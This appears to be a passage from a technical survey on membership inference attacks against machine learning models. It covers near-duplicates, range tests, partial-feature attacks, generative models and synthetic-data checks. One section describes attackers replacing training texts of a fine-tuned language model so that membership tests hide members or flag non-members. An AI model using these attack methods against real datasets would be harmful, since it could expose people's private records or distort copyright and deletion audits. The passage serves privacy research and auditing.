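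A similar limit applies to every classifier. If two inputs get the same label, their boundary distances differ by at most the distance between them. On Li and Zhang's most overfitted network, the average boundary distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. If a near-copy is 0.1 away from a member with the average boundary distance and gets the same label, its own boundary distance is between 0.98 and 1.18. Per-sample calibration doesn't solve the problem, because the near-copy's boundary distance on each shadow model is also within 0.1 of the original's.

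Near-duplicates are common in data from the web, where news sites syndicate articles and mirror each other's pages. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested LiRA on CC-News, a collection of news articles. With the FPR set to 1% on articles that had no near-duplicates in the training data, LiRA flagged as members 99.70% of the non-members that did have one. In classification models, an attacker could do little better than guess whether the exact record was in the training data once its near-duplicates were.

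### Telling a member from its close neighbours

In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) turn this difficulty into a stricter test called strong membership inference. The attacker receives either a randomly chosen member or a plausible record within distance r of that member, and must say which. The attacker's advantage is the share of members labelled as members minus the share of neighbours labelled as members. If r is large enough to cover every possible record, this is ordinary membership inference.

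An attack can pass the ordinary test, which compares members with distant records, and still have no advantage in the strict test, which compares members with their near neighbours. Zhao and colleagues prove this by constructing a classifier whose output is constant around each training point. A member and its neighbours therefore get the same output, while distant records can get a different one.

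Real classifiers came close to this. The researchers made neighbours of 1,000 members from each dataset by changing randomly chosen features, then ran five attacks, two of which used information from inside the model. The attack based on the model's highest confidence had an AUC below 0.6 when a neighbour differed from its member in fewer than five yes-or-no features. On the Location dataset, the loss attack's AUC stayed near 0.5 with one to three changed features and reached 0.7 with ten. Training the attack models on nearby non-members did not help.

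Random changes can produce unrealistic records, but if anything this should make the neighbours easier to recognise. A stronger reason for caution is that not every model responds so evenly to a sample and its neighbours. The neighbourhood attack on language models, described in the previous section, works because replacing one word tends to raise the loss more for members than for non-members. A model's response can therefore contain some information about the exact text, though the CC-News result shows how easily a near-duplicate can produce a false positive.

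### Why missing attributes are hard to recover

Suppose an attacker knows everything in a person's record except whether the person smokes. The attacker can write both versions of the record and use a membership inference attack to test which one was in the training data. The versions differ in a single attribute, so the attacker needs strong membership inference.

Zhao and colleagues also argue the converse, that any successful attack on missing attributes would provide a strong membership test. The tester hides one attribute of a record, uses the attack to restore it, and answers "member" if the restored record matches the original. Their proof has a gap because its last inequality shows that the test's advantage is at most a certain size, while the claim requires it to be at least that size.

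The argument does work for an attack that always restores a member's missing attribute. The tester hides each attribute in turn and answers "member" only if every restored record matches the original. If a non-member differs from a member in one attribute, the attack fills in the member's value when that attribute is hidden, so the restored record doesn't match.

In the experiments, the attacker had to restore 15 hidden yes-or-no attributes, or five numerical ones for images. The attacker's success rate was less than 0.7 percentage points higher on members than on non-members for all eight versions of the datasets. Making the model overfit more did not help the attacker.

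The advantage was larger for approximate answers, reaching 16.1 points on Location when the researchers accepted any answer at least as close as an average random guess. For 15 yes-or-no attributes, that requires at least eight correct, which random guessing achieves half the time. These results are for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on models that predict a number had an advantage of up to 50 points, and they attribute the difference to the extra information in a numerical prediction.

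### Asking about a region instead

Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, respond to the same difficulty by asking instead whether any training point lies within a range defined by a centre, a distance measure and a radius. For example, someone checking whether a model was trained on their face wants to know about every photograph of them, not just the one they test.

Ordinary membership inference attacks can miss mirrored copies of training images. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without mirrored images, testing mirrored photographs instead of the originals lowered the AUC by 20%. A mirrored photograph looks almost the same to a person, but most of its pixel values have changed, so it can be far from the original under a pixel norm. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that attacks confuse members with their neighbours.

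A range test has three steps:

1. The attacker samples points from the range, such as other photographs of the same person or versions of a sentence with some words replaced.
2. An ordinary attack such as LiRA gives each sampled point a membership score.
3. The attacker discards some of the highest or lowest scores and averages the rest.

The highest score is an unreliable guide, even though one training point is enough to make the answer "yes". The sample will rarely include that point, and ordinary attacks sometimes give unusual inputs high scores by mistake. Suppose five artificial sentences score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0. The last sentence alone makes the maximum 3.0 and raises the average to 0.8. Without the two highest scores, the average is 0.2. Tao and Shokri therefore discard high scores when the samples are artificial and low scores when they are real. For news sentences, they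 kept only the lowest ten of 50 scores.

The table compares this method with running LiRA on only the centre of the range, which was never a training point. For both methods, the correct answer is "yes" if the range contains a training point. TPRs are at 1% FPR.

| Data | Contents of the range | Gain in AUC | TPR, centre only | TPR, range test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | Records that match except in ten columns | 0.9 points | 5.20% | 2.47% |
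| CIFAR-10 | Transformed versions of an image | 1.1 points | 2.12% | 1.53% |
| CelebA | Photographs of the same person | 4.1 points | 1.68% | 1.10% |
| AG News | Sentences with up to eight words replaced | 3.8 points | 0.68% | 0.63% |

On every dataset, the AUC rose but the TPR fell. When a different attack supplied the scores, the AUC rose by 1.2 to 5.4 points, and the TPR rose on two datasets and fell on the other two. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs. Still, nearly all the TPRs are so close to the 1% expected from guessing that a positive range test is very weak evidence.

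Tao and Shokri present the method as a first attempt and tested it under difficult conditions. On CelebA, it improved steadily as the share of real training photographs among the samples rose from zero to half. Widening a range without adding training points made the test worse, because a smaller share of the samples lay near a training point.

Defining membership by a region also changes which results count as errors. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a text as a member if some training text of the same length lies within a tolerance ε of it. Many of LiRA's false positives on CC-News would count as correct under such a definition with a suitable tolerance.

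### Records with missing features

An attacker who knows only part of a record must also consider every record that matches the known part. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that completes the record without sampling from these matches. The attack requires the model's weights. It sets the unknown features to zero, then uses the gradient to adjust them to lower the loss. The completed record should look more like real data if the known part comes from a member, so the attack measures how far the record is from typical records of its class and compares this with the result from a shadow model.

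The attack began to work when the attacker knew roughly half of the features. With 40% of the features missing, the AUC was about 0.6 on STL-10, a set of photographs.

Wang and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows only a woman's race, age and gender. The attacker tests a hospital model trained on diabetic patients and concludes that she has diabetes. In a simulation with real patient data, four versions of the attack had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.65.

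Even a perfect attack would not justify this conclusion. The attack counts someone as a non-member only if no training record shares their known features, so a positive result means only that some patient in the data has Alice's race, age and gender. If 50 people in the town match that description and one of them is in the data, the chance that it is Alice is 2%, unless the attacker knows more. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) makes the same objection with a neighbour called Neil, who could plausibly deny being in the data because others share the attributes the attacker knows.

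### Counting generated samples near the query

Models that generate images usually return no labels or confidence scores, as Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, point out, so most attacks on classifiers don't carry over directly. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, instead count how many generated images land near the image in question:

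score of x = (number of generated images within distance ε of x) / (number of generated images)

A high score suggests that x is a member, but what the score measures depends on ε, the radius of the ball around x. If ε is tiny, hardly any generated images land inside the ball, so most scores are zero. If ε is large, the ball around a handwritten 7 contains thousands of ordinary 7s, so the score mostly measures how typical the digit is.

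Hilprecht and colleagues tested several radii on two kinds of generator trained on MNIST digits, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN). They imagined a regulator who receives two groups of images, 100 from the training set and 100 others. The regulator ranks all 200 by score and picks the group with more images in the top half. The table shows how often that group was the training images.

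| How the radius is set | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from an image to its nearest generated image | 99.75% | 74.84% |
| Closest 0.01% of all pairs | 91.75% | 71.94% |
| Closest 0.1% of all pairs | 95.50% | 59.68% |
| Closest 1% of all pairs | 58.50% | 51.61% |

With a million generated images, each ball with the 1% radius would contain 10,000 of them on average, and the test would be little better than guessing. With the median radius, half of the candidate images have a generated image in their ball.

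The attack was right 99.75% of the time for groups of images but only about 60% of the time for single images from the same VAE, so the group result does not mean that it can identify individual images. On average, then, 60 of the 100 top-ranked images are members. If the images are independent, that number typically varies by only three or four, so the correct group almost always has the majority. When the training set was four times as large, accuracy fell to 57.5% for groups and 50.8% for single images.

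Distance here is the straight-line distance between images after each is reduced to 40 numbers. Two images with the same 40 numbers get the same score, even if only one was in the training data. *GAN-Leaks* (2019) needs no radius because it scores each image by how closely the generator can reproduce it, but a near-copy of a member will still get a similar score. Such attacks can also require many samples. According to *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models* (2023), an attacker who sees only a model's random outputs needs about 100,000 of them per query for an AUC close to 0.60.

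### When distance misses the exact record

Companies that release synthetic data often test privacy by measuring how far synthetic records are from the nearest training records. They compare this with the distances for real records not used in training. If the synthetic records are no closer, the dataset passes.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found in *The DCR Delusion* that datasets can pass this test and still reveal members. In one experiment, every synthetic dataset passed, but membership inference had an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of 1,000 training records.

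In the clearest case, only one person in a census dataset had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When this person's record was in the training data, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained that value, and when it was not, none did. Checking for the value would therefore give an AUC of 0.96. The distance test missed this because a single column hardly affects the total distance. The synthetic records with the revealing value were not the closest to the person's real record.

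In this case, a positive result does point to one exact record, because no other record in the dataset could have supplied the value.

### Changing the answer without changing membership

A test for regions works only if the region in the definition matches the one to which the model responds. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, exploit the mismatch between them. They call a text a member if the training data contain at least one of its neighbours, and they use four definitions of a neighbour. An attacker then replaces some of the training texts in one of two ways:

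- **To hide a member,** the attacker starts with an unrelated text and changes it until it barely qualifies as a neighbour, for example by sharing seven consecutive tokens with the target. This text replaces a real neighbour.
- **To make a non-member look like a member,** the attacker starts with a real neighbour and changes it until it no longer qualifies, while keeping the model's internal response to it close to its response to the target. This text replaces an unrelated one.

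Neither replacement changes whether the target is a member under the chosen definition. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Pythia-6.9B on data altered in both ways, using one replacement for each member and ten for each non-member. The table gives AUCs for a test that compares the model's loss with a reference model's.

| Definition of a neighbour | Original data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
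| Shares seven consecutive tokens | 0.647 | 0.089 |
| Similar sentence embedding | 0.632 | 0.281 |
| Small edit distance | 0.642 | 0.337 |
| Exact match only | 0.625 | 0.022 |

An AUC of 0.089 means that the test ranks a random non-member as more member-like than a random member 91% of the time, even though the members, as defined by exact match, were still in the training data unchanged. This may be partly because the training data also contained ten imitations of each non-member.

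Mangaokar and colleagues also prove a trade-off. Define a test's advantage as its average score for members minus its average score for non-members. The theorem concerns an attacker who can replace all of a target's neighbours, and it states that

advantage on original data + advantage on altered data ≤ δ*

where δ* measures how imperfectly the replacements imitate the texts whose effect they are meant to copy. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero. A test that scores members 0.3 higher on the original data must then score them at least 0.3 lower on the altered data. The theorem does not guarantee that good imitations exist, but the experiments found effective ones for all four definitions.

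A broader definition of a neighbour makes it harder to create false positives but easier to hide members, so changing the radius does not remove the weakness. Combining evidence from many texts did not help either. With the seven-token definition, the p-value for a whole set of members rose from 0.007, strong evidence of membership, to 0.999. For non-members, it fell from 0.952 to below 0.001.

These experiments used fine-tuning, where each text has more influence than in a huge pretraining dataset, and the tests were weak even on the original data. The attacker also has to choose the targets before training and get the altered texts into the data. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that a disgruntled author might do this to support a false copyright claim. Ordinary near-duplicates cause similar false positives without an attacker.

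### Privacy, copyright and deletion

For privacy, a positive result caused by a near-copy may be as serious as one caused by the exact record. A model that reveals a reworded version of someone's medical record still reveals their illness. A negative result from an exact test can also be falsely reassuring, because the model may have trained on another photograph of the same person. It is therefore often better to test for any record within a certain distance of the original, but the distance measure has to ensure that nearby records share what makes the original sensitive. For a photograph of Alice, the range should include other photographs of her and exclude those of people who only share her age, race and gender.

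In a copyright dispute, the source of a text may matter as much as its content. Suppose a news agency licenses an article to 20 websites, and an AI company has permission to use one site's copy. A positive test on another site's version does not establish that the company copied that site, because the licensed copy could have produced the same result. The test would be better evidence that the model trained on the article in some form.

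If a client asks a company to remove an image and a later test is still positive, the company may have ignored the request, or it may have deleted that file but kept a near-copy from elsewhere. To tell which happened, the client could compare the target model with shadow models trained on the near-copies but not on the image. The client would first have to find the near-copies, and the near-chance results for classification models suggest that the comparison would leave little evidence about the image itself.

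A unique detail offers a better chance of distinguishing the exact sample from its neighbours, as the "Holland-Netherlands" record shows. A publisher could add a different random phrase to each copy of a text before releasing it, then test whether the model has learned a particular phrase. This would help only with future releases, and only if the phrase remains after others copy or clean the text.
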